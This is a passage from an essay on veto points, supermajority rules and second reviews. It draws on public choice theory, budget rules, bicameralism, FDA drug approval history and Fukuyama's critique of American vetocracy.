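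The required 7/16 of the voters is still less than half, and it assumes that the two chambers' constituencies cut across each other completely, which is true of no real legislature. If both chambers represent the same constituencies, a quarter of the voters is enough again. An American senator's state contains whole House districts, and Buchanan and Tullock regard this arrangement as a much weaker safeguard. It can even give some groups what they call a "prefabricated bargain", and they give the example of American farmers, who were well placed in both chambers. Disciplined parties would have a similar effect.

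Buchanan and Tullock treat the president as a third chamber that is elected by the whole country and should veto deals most voters oppose. But presidents have won with fewer votes than their opponents, most recently in 2016, so this safeguard is not reliable either. Grofman and colleagues also remark that almost nobody followed up the model empirically in nearly five decades.

### A two-thirds rule for public money

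McGinnis and Rappaport apply this reasoning to the federal budget in *Supermajority rules as a constitutional solution* (1999). A lobby gains much from its own subsidy and very little from opposing anyone else's, since most of the savings would go to other taxpayers. Almost everyone belongs to some group that receives a subsidy. Most people would be better off if all the groups gave up their subsidies, but no group gains by giving up its own first. They think this is why domestic federal spending took more than 17 times as large a share of national income in the 1990s as in 1910.

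An essay from the Hoover Institution proposes two rules as the remedy. Any new entitlement, meaning a benefit that continues without a yearly vote, would need the support of two-thirds of Congress. Discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year, would need the same support only if its total exceeded 90% of the previous year's. The 90% threshold is meant to weaken holdouts. If every spending bill needed two-thirds, a third of the members could threaten to shut down the government unless they got more money. With the threshold, a simple majority could keep most of the government running.

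According to the essay, a higher threshold would stop a larger proportion of bad programmes than good ones, because programmes with large benefits for nearly everyone, such as defence against invasion, attract more votes than programmes that pay a small group. This works only to the extent that votes follow benefits. A subsidy that reaches two-thirds of the districts could pass easily, while a programme for children, who do not vote, could fail.

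The plan would also let a minority change the status quo. With a fallback of 90% of the previous year's budget, just over a third of either chamber could force a 10% cut every year, so a budget of $100 billion would fall to $90 billion, then $81 billion, then $72.9 billion. Baker and Dinkin (1999), in *Getting from Here to There*, expect such cuts to continue until two-thirds of the members are ready to approve a total. Existing entitlements, however, would continue automatically, so a pensioner whose benefit dates from 1935 would be safer than someone hoping for a benefit that Congress had not yet created.

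Baker and Dinkin agree that interest groups push spending too high, but they doubt that the amendment could ever be adopted. By the 1990 census, 32 states had more weight in the Senate than their populations would justify, and Baker had found that this brought them money. In 1995 federal transfers left residents of the ten smallest states an average of $356 better off and residents of the ten largest $446 worse off. Thirteen states can block an amendment. McGinnis and Rappaport had assumed that people could not easily tell whether the new rule would help or hurt them, but the small states can tell, and the reasoning of *The Calculus of Consent* fails in that situation.

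They also expect interest groups to evade the rule. For example, Congress could replace a subsidy for widget makers with a minimum price and limits on imports, which require no public spending. The Hoover essay concedes that this will happen to some extent, and that Congress might, for example, make supermarkets give elderly customers a discount. But it argues that supermarkets would fight such a law harder than taxpayers fight a subsidy. Baker and Dinkin answer that groups such as farmers, whose subsidies now meet little resistance, would also meet little resistance to other favours.

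Baker and Dinkin would therefore require a supermajority for all legislation. McGinnis and Rappaport reject this because laws that serve the public, such as limits on pollution, often have a few powerful opponents, and a supermajority rule makes it easier for them to block such laws, as Hamilton warned. Baker and Dinkin think regulation more often has industry support. Both sides argue mainly from examples, and which side is right probably varies by industry.

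The law professor Elizabeth Garrett complained in *A fiscal Constitution with supermajority voting rules* that the proposal ignored supermajority requirements that had already operated for years. The Hoover essay itself reports that Congress got around its own spending caps in 1998 by treating the Y2K computer problem as an unforeseen emergency, although a constitutional rule would be harder to evade than a cap set by ordinary law. The economist Brian Knight (2000) studied American states that require a supermajority to raise taxes and found that the requirement lowered taxes, so such rules can evidently constrain legislatures. His result does not show whether the prevented taxes would have paid for waste or something useful.

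### Does the status quo deserve a privilege?

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, even if the result is a tie. It must treat all voters alike (anonymity) and both options alike (neutrality). And if the vote is tied, one voter's change of mind must break the tie. A 60% rule for new spending is not neutral, because 55% of the voters can block the spending but cannot pass it.

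The political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) made the objection using Buchanan and Tullock's own assumption that people do not know which side of future votes they will be on. But he counted two ways of losing, since a law they oppose may pass or a law they favour may fail. In a simple example, a committee has five members, each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal.

| Votes needed | Chance that you oppose a law and it passes | Chance that you favour a law and it fails | Chance of losing either way |
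|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

Michael Taylor proved in 1969 that, on Douglas Rae's assumptions, simple majority gives each member of a group of any size the best chance of getting their way.

Rae's result depends on the passage of an unwanted law being exactly as bad as the failure of a wanted one. In the committee of five, raising the threshold from three votes to four is worthwhile only if the first loss hurts more than one and a half times as much as the second, and raising it from four to five only if it hurts more than four times as much. Rae and the defenders of high thresholds disagree largely about how much worse the first loss is. It could well be much worse for laws that confiscate property or imprison people, but it is hard to see why it would be for a change in farm subsidies.

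The privilege also depends on the starting point. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. Under unanimity the neighbours can get clean air only by paying the owners to install filters, because the owners can refuse any other deal. If the neighbours had started with a right to clean air, the factory would have had to pay them. The philosopher Brian Barry (1965) imagined five strangers in a railway compartment with no sign to say whether smoking is allowed. It seems arbitrary to make either smoking or clean air the default unless everyone agrees otherwise, and a simple majority vote looks like the fair solution. Early reviewers complained that *The Calculus of Consent* favoured the status quo for this reason. Robert Tollison's foreword to a later edition replies by citing the research on voting that the book inspired, which does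 not really answer the complaint.

Rappaport has a better reply in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*. He accepts that a supermajority rule privileges one outcome and that this needs justification, but he thinks justifications are often available. Interest groups tilt Congress toward spending, he argues, so a higher threshold for spending restores the balance. Constitutional provisions last longer than ordinary laws and are harder to repeal, so they should have to meet a higher standard to pass. He compares a supermajority rule to a rule that someone who knows he overeats sets to make it harder for himself to eat.

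If the bias is real, this is a good argument, but it has to be made one subject at a time. The second chamber, the president's veto and the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which are the veto points people usually argue about, apply to most subjects, so the argument doesn't easily extend to them. Someone who accepts Rappaport's reasoning about spending still needs a separate reason to support them, especially as they also protect the subsidies that interest groups won long ago.

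### Stable rules and investment

One reason might be that stability is valuable whatever the rules are, as Madison argued with his example of the merchant. Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) applies the argument to people who lent money to the English state. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend to them, repaid late or not at all, and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors. After the revolution of 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise or spend money, and by 1701 he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to about 3% in the 1730s.

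On this reading, a ruler who could no longer break his promises on his own found it easier to borrow. Later work has weakened this account. The economic historian Gregory Clark (1996) found no sign in returns on land and other private assets from the 1540s onward that investors felt safer after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high for decades and rose and fell with wars. The political scientist David Stasavage (2003) argues that lenders' confidence depended on whether the Whigs, the party many of them supported, controlled Parliament. If so, creditors cared more about who held the veto than whether one existed. The settlement also did not produce a weak state, since king and Parliament together taxed and borrowed far more than the Stuarts had.

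The widest test is *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000), in which the political economist Witold Henisz built an index of political constraints for 157 countries between 1960 and 1994. The index counts the independent bodies that can block a change in policy and gives a higher score when different parties control them. Countries with higher scores had faster growth in income per person, after he controlled for other common explanations of growth. Each additional veto point adds less to the score than the one before, so the result supports moving from an unchecked ruler to a few checks much more than moving from four checks to five.

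The finding is still a correlation. Growth may help countries keep constraints on their rulers, or something else may cause both. Edward Glaeser and colleagues (2004) concluded that several standard measures of limits on government mostly reflect recent election results rather than lasting rules. They also found that many poor countries had escaped poverty under dictators who chose good policies.

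High thresholds affect the size of changes as well as their number. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, points out that as a law becomes harder to amend, the amendments that do pass become more incremental. Investors may like small changes, but they are a problem when circumstances change so much that small adjustments are not enough.

### Deficits that nobody will close

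Budgets are the best-studied example. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, describe a country with a deficit that everyone agrees must end. Either of two groups can block a plan, and whichever gives in first will pay the larger share of the taxes. Suppose each month of delay costs each group $1 billion, and a group pays $8 billion more if it gives in first than if the other group does. Each will hold out for another month if it thinks the chance of the other giving in during that month is more than one in eight. If the standoff lasts longer than eight months, each group will have lost more from the delay than the $8 billion they were fighting over.

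This is the decision cost in Buchanan and Tullock's model, and it can be very large. The deficit grows while the two groups wait, so a veto here doesn't preserve the status quo in any useful sense.

The evidence mostly supports the theory, though researchers dispute which vetoes matter. Nouriel Roubini and Jeffrey Sachs (1989) found that after the oil shock of 1973, deficits in rich democracies were larger under multiparty coalitions. Per-Anders Edin and Henry Ohlsson (1991) reanalysed the data and traced the effect to minority governments, which need votes from parties outside the cabinet. James Poterba (1994) compared American states that ran into unexpected deficits in the late 1980s and found that those where one party held both the governorship and the legislature closed the gap faster. Alesina, Silvia Ardagna and Francesco Trebbi (2006) studied a larger set of countries and found that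 governments were more likely to repair their budgets during a crisis, soon after taking office, and when the executive faced fewer constraints.

These results don't directly contradict Henisz, because a country can gain from constraints that stop its government from seizing property and lose from the same constraints when it needs to raise a tax. But they do mean that constraints that help growth on average can still do serious harm in a crisis.

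California had something close to the two-thirds rule for spending from 1933, when its legislature began to need two-thirds of each chamber to pass a budget. In February 2009, with the state running out of cash, Republican senator Abel Maldonado supplied one of the last votes, and in return the legislature agreed to put a new primary election system on the ballot. By July the budget was badly short again, and the state was paying some of its bills with IOUs. In 2010 voters lowered the threshold for the budget to a simple majority but kept two-thirds for tax increases. Budgets have generally passed on time since then, though the recovering economy may also have helped, as may a provision in the same measure that stopped legislators' pay when a budget was late. McGinnis and Rappaport's 90% fallback would have let a majority keep most payments going in 2009, but it would not have closed the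 gap, because the state's revenue had fallen by more than a tenth.

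## The case from error: when a second review prevents mistakes

In Buchanan and Tullock's account, voters want different things, and a high threshold protects those who would lose the vote. The case from error applies even when everyone wants the same thing. People who share a goal can still misjudge a proposal, and a second reviewer may notice what the first one missed. Hamilton argued that this works because people in different positions rarely make the same mistake at the same time. Economists have since worked out how much a second review is worth, and the answer depends heavily on whether reviewers' mistakes differ as Hamilton thought.

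### Both must approve, or either may

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1986) compares two ways of organizing reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, much as a bill in Congress must pass both the House and the Senate. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve a proposal, just as a novelist needs only one publisher to accept a book.

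Suppose that two reviewers judge independently, and that each approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved, so 64% of good proposals and 9% of bad ones pass both reviews.

| Who must approve | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
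| All of three | 51% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% |

Out of 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones, the second reviewer's veto stops 16 more good ones and 21 more bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the veto is worthwhile when a bad proposal does more than 16/21, or about 0.76, times as much harm as a good one does good. If bad proposals do less harm than that, it is better to let either reviewer approve a proposal alone.

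The answer changes if most proposals are good. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 of them good, the veto stops 144 good ones and 21 bad ones. It is then worthwhile only if the harm from a bad proposal is at least about 6.9 times the benefit of a good one. Hamilton and Madison, however, thought their legislatures passed a great many bad laws, so they saw little loss in a second review.

Further vetoes are harder to justify because the earlier reviewers have already stopped most bad proposals. With equal numbers of good and bad proposals, a third veto is worth adding only if the harm from a bad proposal is at least about twice the benefit from a good one, and a fourth only if it is at least 5.4 times.

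### Extra reviewers without extra vetoes

An extra reviewer can be useful without a veto. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to committees, in which a set number of members must approve. In the example above, three reviewers who decide by majority approve more good proposals and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer. A chain of vetoes cannot approve more good proposals than a single reviewer, because a veto can only stop proposals. Giving each of the three a veto is better than majority rule only if a bad proposal does at least about twice as much harm as a good one does good, again assuming equal numbers of good and bad proposals.

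A committee of five such reviewers deciding by majority would do better still, approving 94% of good proposals and 16% of bad ones. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, similarly concluded that an organization with enough fallible reviewers in the right arrangement could decide almost perfectly, but that the cost of reviewing prevents this.

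The case from error supports collecting more independent judgements, but it supports giving each judge a veto only where wrongly approving a proposal is much worse than wrongly rejecting one.

The law professor Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, prefers advisory second opinions to binding ones, other things being equal. If two binding opinions conflict, the status quo usually continues. He cites Samuel Johnson's remark that a sick man whose two doctors disagree cannot lie down and die between them, but must do something. An advisory opinion can inform the decision without blocking it.

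The drawback of a review that only advises is that the person in charge can ignore it. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, asked eleven outside advisers about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten thought the one favourable trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June. The manufacturer abandoned it in 2024, after few patients had taken it.

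### When reviewers share a blind spot

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer instead passes 90% of the bad proposals that the first one passed, because both learned the same wrong idea in the same courses, together they approve 27% of bad proposals instead of 9%. If the second reviewer still turns down a fifth of the good proposals that the first one passed, and good and bad proposals are equally common, the veto stops 16 good ones for every 3 bad ones. It is then worthwhile only if a bad proposal does more than 5.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. If nine proposals in ten are good, a bad one must do more than 48 times as much harm.

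A second reviewer who always agrees with the first only adds delay. The worst kind shares the first one's blind spots but has extra reasons to refuse good proposals. In a crisis, for example, a chamber controlled by the opposition may share the majority's alarm, and so miss the majority's mistakes, but still block sound bills on other subjects to deny the government credit.

Vermeule describes two ways in which opinions come to resemble each other. First, experts with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, whether or not they talk to each other. In laboratory experiments that asked people to estimate quantities, three to six opinions gave most of the accuracy that any larger number could. Second, in an information cascade, a reviewer copies an earlier opinion because forming a new one takes effort, and later reviewers mistake the copies for independent support. Organizations can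 prevent cascades by giving the second reviewer all the evidence that the first one had, or by hiding the first opinion, but hiding it does not prevent mistakes that come from shared training.

A second reviewer whose weaknesses differ from the first's can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one who shares them. Krishna Ladha (1992) gives an extreme example, in which three people are each right 80% of the time and two others only 30%. On average, three of the five are right. If their mistakes offset one another so that exactly three are right every time, the majority is never wrong. This result depends on majority voting, though, and a person who is right 30% of the time would block most good proposals if given a veto.

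Reviewers may also work differently when they know that someone else will check. Vermeule reports that doctors sometimes take more care if a colleague will review their diagnosis, which is known as the sentinel effect. But reviewers may also become too conventional, or careless, like legislators who leave their mistakes for a court to catch. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a university department where documents passed through many reviewers and still had glaring errors because everyone assumed someone else was reading closely. If knowing about the other reviewer made each of two reviewers pass 55% of bad proposals instead of 30%, together they would pass about 30%, no better than one careful reviewer, and would still reject more than a third of the good ones.

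### The Patriot Act

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the surveillance law that followed the September 11 attacks, shows how the same alarm can affect several checks at once. The House Judiciary Committee voted 36 to 0 for a more limited version than the Bush administration wanted, but House leaders replaced it with a text close to the Senate's before the full House voted on October 12. The Senate, which Madison expected to calm the House, had passed its own version the day before.

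The final bill reached the House on October 23 and passed the next day by 357 votes to 66. The Senate passed it on October 25 by 98 to 1, and President Bush signed it on October 26. Letters containing anthrax had closed many congressional offices that month, and few members are likely to have read the bill closely. Each chamber and the president could have stopped it, but they were all reacting to the same attacks, relied largely on what the executive told them, and knew that voters would blame them if they refused and another attack followed. A third chamber with the same information and the same voters would probably not have changed the outcome.

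People still disagree about whether the act as a whole was a mistake. Its section 215 later became the legal basis for collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Judges of the secret court that supervises such surveillance repeatedly approved the programme after hearing only the government's side. Section 215 also had an expiry date, so Congress had to reconsider it, and renewed it in 2006, 2010 and 2011. Most of the public knew nothing about the phone records until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents in 2013.

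Later reviews went against the programme. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 a federal appeals court heard both sides and ruled that section 215 did not authorize the programme, and Congress ended it within weeks. The earlier reviewers had the same power to stop the programme, but they had less information or heard from only one side.

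The act also illustrates Vermeule's point about the order of review. It doesn't matter which chamber votes first if the second is there to offer a different perspective, but if it is there to cool tempers, the calmer chamber should always vote second. The Constitution fixes the order only for bills to raise revenue, which must start in the House, and Vermeule traces that rule to a bargain between large and small states.

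### When two chambers beat one

In *Bicameralism*, the law professor Levmore (1992) expects two chambers to produce less government intervention and less hasty legislation than one, which makes a second chamber attractive to people who want those results. He also considers the power of whoever sets the order of votes. Suppose that a majority prefers plan A to plan B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A leader who wants A can have the chamber choose between B and C first. B wins, and A then beats B. With a different order, the same leader could get B or C. If a second chamber must approve the same plan and its own leaders set the order of its votes, this manipulation has to succeed in both chambers. But a plan that beats every rival in both chambers still passes with bare majorities, whereas a supermajority rule might stop it.

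Madison wanted the second chamber to differ from the first, and a simple model shows how much a difference can matter. Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, imagines dividing a single legislature into two houses. If each house's share of a bill's supporters matches its share of the members, a bare majority of all members can pass the bill in both. If the houses are equally large but five-eighths of the supporters sit in one, the bill needs about two-thirds of all members. The other house has only three-eighths of the supporters, and they must still be a majority there.

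In the US Congress, 81% of all members sit in the House of Representatives. If about 86% of a bill's supporters sit there, the bill needs the support of two-thirds of all members to pass both chambers. A small difference between the chambers therefore has much the same effect as a high supermajority rule. Two similar chambers may catch each other's drafting mistakes, but they will tend to share deeper misjudgements.

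*Voting in the Bicameral Congress* (Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh, 2012) estimates how often Congress rejects good bills and passes bad ones, using bills that began in the House between 1991 and 2006. In its model, some members vote the same way whatever they learn about a bill, while others vote on what they know about its quality. Senators cannot observe that quality directly, but they treat a large House majority as a good sign. By these estimates, the Senate in effect passes a House bill only if about four-fifths of the House supported it. The chance that Congress rejects a good bill is on average about twice the chance that it passes a bad one. The imbalance was greatest for judiciary bills, where Congress rejected close to 60% of the good ones and passed fewer than 1% of the bad ones. Appropriations bills, which fund the government, were the exception to the pattern.

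If these figures were reliable, a critic could say that Congress fails to pass most of its good judiciary bills, and a defender could reply that it stops nearly all the bad ones. But the model infers the quality of the bills from the votes, assuming that a large part of the House was judging the merits, and nobody went back to check whether the bills were good. The model does predict the share of House bills that pass the Senate much better than the usual model, in which members vote for whatever is closer to their own position. The Senate passed 20% of the House bills. The usual model predicted at least 78%, while the new one predicted 28% or 36%, depending on the version.

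Many of the rejections also involved no real review. Around four in ten House bills never came up for a final vote in the Senate (the paper gives both 37% and 45%), and most of those never left a committee. The size of a majority can be a misleading sign of a bill's quality. About 84% of the representatives who voted on the Patriot Act supported it, which would normally be strong evidence that it was a good bill, but is weak evidence if fear moved most of them in the same direction.

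A careful second review also takes staff and time. Brown and Garlick (2023) examined more than 180,000 bills from 44 American states over ten years. In states with professional legislatures, where members have the resources to study bills, each chamber checked the other's work fairly actively. In other states, the chambers mostly endorsed each other's bills, so bills got little more than one review.

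A veto can also improve a proposal before anyone votes on it. *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts 2015) models people who want to change a policy and can spend effort on the quality of their proposals, meaning features that all sides value, such as lower costs or less corruption. A veto player who likes the status quo accepts a change only if its quality outweighs their dislike of its direction. A skilled sponsor who badly wants the change will then produce a much better proposal than a lone moderate decision-maker would have demanded. But if the status quo is already moderate, no sponsor cares enough to meet the veto player's extra demand, and all of them put in less effort. The model therefore supports a veto over changes to policies that are far from the centre, provided capable people want to change them.

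### Drug approval as a test

Drug approval offers better evidence about errors than lawmaking does, because researchers can often find out later whether a drug worked. It is also the best-documented approval gate, and people who propose similar gates for AI models often cite it.

Under a 1938 American law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the deadline. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate and returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly for more than a year. In that time British doctors reported nerve damage in patients, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

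In November 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, some of whose mothers had taken samples that Merrell gave to doctors.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected, and she never formally rejected the drug. She kept the decision open until the information arrived, which was especially valuable because the harm was irreversible. She was also the sort of second reviewer Vermeule's argument calls for. She had no stake in the drug, and she distrusted the reports that Merrell, which had a product to sell, relied on from its own doctors.

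Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it by default if the FDA had not answered in time. Both chambers passed the law without a dissenting vote amid alarm over thalidomide, but its provisions were only loosely related to that case. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, and requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it, because it worked well as a sedative.

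In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the new requirement. About 42 new drugs a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, compared with about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

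Peltzman's estimate is probably too high. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that research had also become less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, though the fall was smaller than in the United States. So the law seems to explain only part of the decline. The market had also removed bad drugs less well than Peltzman's argument requires. He believed that doctors and patients soon stopped using drugs that didn't work, but when the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products from before 1962, it found about 1,050 of them ineffective.

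### One standard of proof for every disease

The FDA took the 1962 law to mean that a company should normally provide two convincing trials. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in any one trial. If a useful drug has a 90% chance of looking effective in each trial, 81% of useful drugs will pass both, but only about one useless drug in 1,600 will. The first trial alone stops nearly all the useless drugs, so the second has few left to catch. Out of 100 useful and 100 useless drugs, the second trial stops 9 useful ones and about 2.4 useless ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if approving a useless drug does at least about 3.7 times as much harm as approving a useful one does good, even before counting the cost and delay of the trial.

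Two trials can also miss the same harm, for example if both last only a few months and the harm takes years to appear. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial with other supporting evidence. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2014) found that the agency had relied on a single main trial for more than a third of the uses it approved for new drugs between 2005 and 2012.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the standard for approving drugs should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases. They weighed the harm of giving patients a useless drug with side effects against the harm of denying them one that works. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, so wrongly rejecting a drug for it is very harmful. The best standard for it would let a useless drug pass a trial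 about 24% to 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best figure is between 1% and 1.5%. The usual standard of 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

The exact figures depend on debatable assumptions, for example that half of the drugs in trials work. The calculation also assumes that the approval standard doesn't affect which drugs companies test. If the FDA let a quarter of useless drugs through, companies would have more reason to test weak ones, and the best standard would then be stricter than the calculated one. But the difference between the two cancers is so large that the main conclusion probably still holds.

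Aidt and Giovannoni (2004), in *Constitutional Rules*, describe the same problem in constitutions. Some reforms hurt the losers a little and others hurt them terribly. A single threshold high enough to stop the terrible reforms also blocks the mild ones, and in the worst case it blocks nearly everything. One remedy is to set different thresholds for different subjects, as Buchanan and Tullock also recommended. Another is to ration vetoes, which gives people a reason to save them for the proposals that would hurt them most.

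Even a well-chosen standard can become stricter in practice, because reviewers get more blame for approving something harmful than for rejecting or delaying something useful. People could see the children thalidomide harmed, but they can rarely identify a patient who died because a drug arrived late. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in 1974 that he knew of no congressional committee that had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, although committees had often investigated it for approving one.

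In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. The companies still had to meet the same legal standard of proof, so most of the gain came from a shorter wait for the decision. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last weeks before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, so some reviewers had probably rushed.

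## The case against: blocked reform and political decay

Critics of veto points think that safeguards throughout American government harm the people they are meant to protect, much as a drug review harms patients who wait years for a useful drug. The best known of these critics is Francis Fukuyama, a Stanford political scientist, who made his argument in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013).

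### How checks become vetocracy

Fukuyama argues that the Constitution's long-standing checks cause more trouble now because the parties have moved far apart while staying about equally popular, and because interest groups have multiplied. Washington had 175 registered lobbying firms in 1971 and 2,500 ten years later. When the parties overlapped, a bill that needed votes from both could usually get them. Now someone with a reason to refuse is likely to control at least one stage of a bill's passage. Fukuyama calls the result vetocracy, in which checks and balances make it "extremely difficult" for an electoral majority to decide anything.

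His example of a minority using this power is the October 2013 shutdown, when the Tea Party wing of the Republican Party, a minority even within Congress, helped to close much of the federal government for 16 days in an attempt to stop President Obama's health law. He contrasts the American budget process with Britain's, in which the Treasury writes the budget and the House of Commons usually accepts or rejects it within a week or two. An American budget spends months in committees, and its sponsors bargain for support one member at a time.

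Fukuyama criticizes the bad laws Congress passes as well as its failure to pass good ones. After the financial crisis of 2008, he argues, Congress could have capped the size of banks in a few pages. Instead it passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which ran to hundreds of pages and ordered regulators to write many more pages of rules. He blames the banks' lobbyists, though he admits that nobody can trace particular votes to their donations. A cap might not have worked, since Lehman Brothers, whose collapse set off the worst of the panic, was much smaller than the largest banks.

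Fukuyama calls the long-run result political decay, in which institutions stop working well and the people who benefit from them block repairs. Americans distrust their government, so Congress ties agencies down with detailed rules and lets citizens enforce them in court. The agencies become slow and expensive, which confirms the distrust and makes voters unwilling to pay for better ones. This charge is harder for defenders of veto points to answer than the charge that vetoes block a few good laws. Hamilton could treat each wrongful rejection as a single loss, but Fukuyama thinks the losses add up, because any reform of the system must get past its existing veto points.

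Fukuyama's main case is the harbour in Oakland, California. In the 1970s the port planned to deepen it for a new generation of container ships. The plan needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, two federal wildlife agencies and their state counterparts. Opponents went to court over each proposal for dumping the mud, and the port had no final plan until 1994, at many times the original cost. Fukuyama adds in *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (The American Interest, 2016) that Rotterdam deepened its harbour in far less time. Because the mud was toxic, some of the early proposals may have deserved a challenge, but it is hard to believe that a careful review needed more than a decade.

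Veto points can also stop a project that few people oppose. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal plan to create jobs for unemployed people in Oakland, California, and counted 70 agreements that it needed. If each agreement independently had a 99% chance of being reached, the whole plan would have about a 49% chance of success. At 95% each, its chance would fall below 3%. Officials can bargain, and a first refusal is rarely final, so these figures understate the chance of success, but bargaining takes time.

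### When doing nothing changes the law

The political scientist Jacob Hacker disputes one possible defence of veto points, that blocking a bill at least leaves things as they were. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) asked why Americans were losing protection against illness, unemployment and poverty in old age even though opponents of welfare programmes had rarely managed to abolish one. Much of his answer is policy drift, a change in what a law does because conditions change and nobody revises it. Farrell (2005) explains in *Layering and Drift* that the American system has so many veto points that abolishing a large programme is extremely difficult, which makes people on the left too confident that their programmes are safe. The same veto points stop supporters from updating a programme, so its opponents can get much of what they want by waiting.

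Congress sets the federal minimum wage in dollars, with no automatic adjustment for inflation. The last increase, to $7.25 an hour, took effect in July 2009. By the summer of 2025 consumer prices had risen by about half, so $7.25 bought what $4.83 had bought in 2009. Inflation had cut the wage's value by about a third without a vote, whereas opponents would have needed both chambers and the president's signature to cut it to $4.83 in 2009.

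Tsebelis's model helps to explain who gains when reform is blocked. Suppose that, in 2009 prices, the House and the president want a minimum wage of $10 and the sixtieth senator wants $5. At $7.25 no change can pass, because the senator wants less and the others want more. Inflation then cuts the wage's real value below $5. At $4.83 the senator will accept an increase, but only to $5.17 (about $7.75 in 2025 money), since anything higher would be further from $5 than the current wage. The senator could never have won a vote for a wage this low, but gets it by blocking increases.

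Blocking has less effect where other governments can act. Thirty states have set minimum wages above the federal $7.25, and only about one in a hundred hourly workers earned that amount or less in 2023. Drift is harmful only if the original law was worth keeping, and it doesn't always shrink the government. Since 1984, single retirees have owed income tax on some of their Social Security benefits once their income passes $25,000. Congress has never adjusted that figure, so inflation makes more retirees owe the tax without anyone voting to raise it.

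Some laws drift because people find new uses for them. Crooked Timber's *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift* (2010) describes an example from Hacker and his co-author Paul Pierson, in which hedge-fund managers used an obscure, decades-old rule to have their fees taxed at the lower capital gains rate. An attempt to close the loophole failed in the Senate. Congress narrowed it in 2017 but did not close it.

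Legislators can prevent the simplest kind of drift by writing automatic adjustments into the law. Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975, so a veto now protects their value. But a bill to index the minimum wage would have to pass the same veto points that stop Congress from raising it. Drift also weakens Madison's argument for stability, because people who depend on a law cannot plan around its effects if these change with the inflation rate, even when its wording stays the same.

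### The trouble with building

In April 2020, when hospitals were short of masks and ventilators, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that America had lost the will to build. The journalist Ezra Klein replied that Americans had the will but too many people could say no. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, Klein wrote that American institutions, including Congress, local governments and private companies, have become "biased against action rather than toward it".

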